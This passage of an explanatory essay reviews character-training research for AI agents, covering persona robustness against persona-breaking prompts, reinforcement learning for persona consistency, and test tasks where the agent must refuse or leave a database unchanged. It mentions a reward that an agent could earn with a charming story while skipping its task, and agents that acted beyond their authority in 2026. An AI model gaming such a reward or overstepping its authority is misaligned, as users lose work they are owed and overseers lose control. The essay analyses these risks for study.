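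Maiya and colleagues gave three open models 11 characters in this way, including a humorous one and a malevolent one. These characters withstood prompts designed to break them better than characters set by a system prompt or by steering the model's activations, the family of methods that includes activation capping. Scores on common tests of general ability hardly changed, which is somewhat reassuring given that prompted personas reduced accuracy. But those tests consist of questions and don't show whether an agent with tools finishes its job.

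Also in 2025, Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning over whole conversations to keep a simulated person consistent. They rewarded the model for lines that fit the persona's description and agreed with earlier lines, and for answering questions about the persona the same way throughout. The models played a patient, a student and a partner for social chat, and inconsistency fell by more than 55%.

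This reward measures how well an agent plays its role, not whether it completes a task. If a developer trained the shop's agent with it, a charming and consistent story about Mags's first summer behind the counter would earn the full reward, and ordering cola would add nothing. The method seems better suited to the simulated users in training sets such as ISE, whose only job is to stay in character.

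Character training could still help an agent if the listed traits described how the character approaches its work, for example that it does what it has promised before reporting back. The persona selection model predicts that such a trait should carry over to tasks outside the training data, and training it would test that prediction directly. The existing experiments trained temperament and values, so they don't show whether work habits carry over.

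### When the right result is no change

All of these methods can make an agent act when it shouldn't, because the training examples and rewards usually come from tasks that require action. The simulated businesses in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* include tasks that don't. In some, the agent has a suitable tool but the policy forbids the request, so it has to refuse, explain why and leave the database unchanged. In others, no tool can do what the caller wants, and the agent has to say so. An agent that acts anyway fails these tasks, however skilfully it uses its tools. Agents that acted beyond their authority in 2026 show why action alone is a poor target, since an unauthorised action raises the count of tool calls as much as a useful one.
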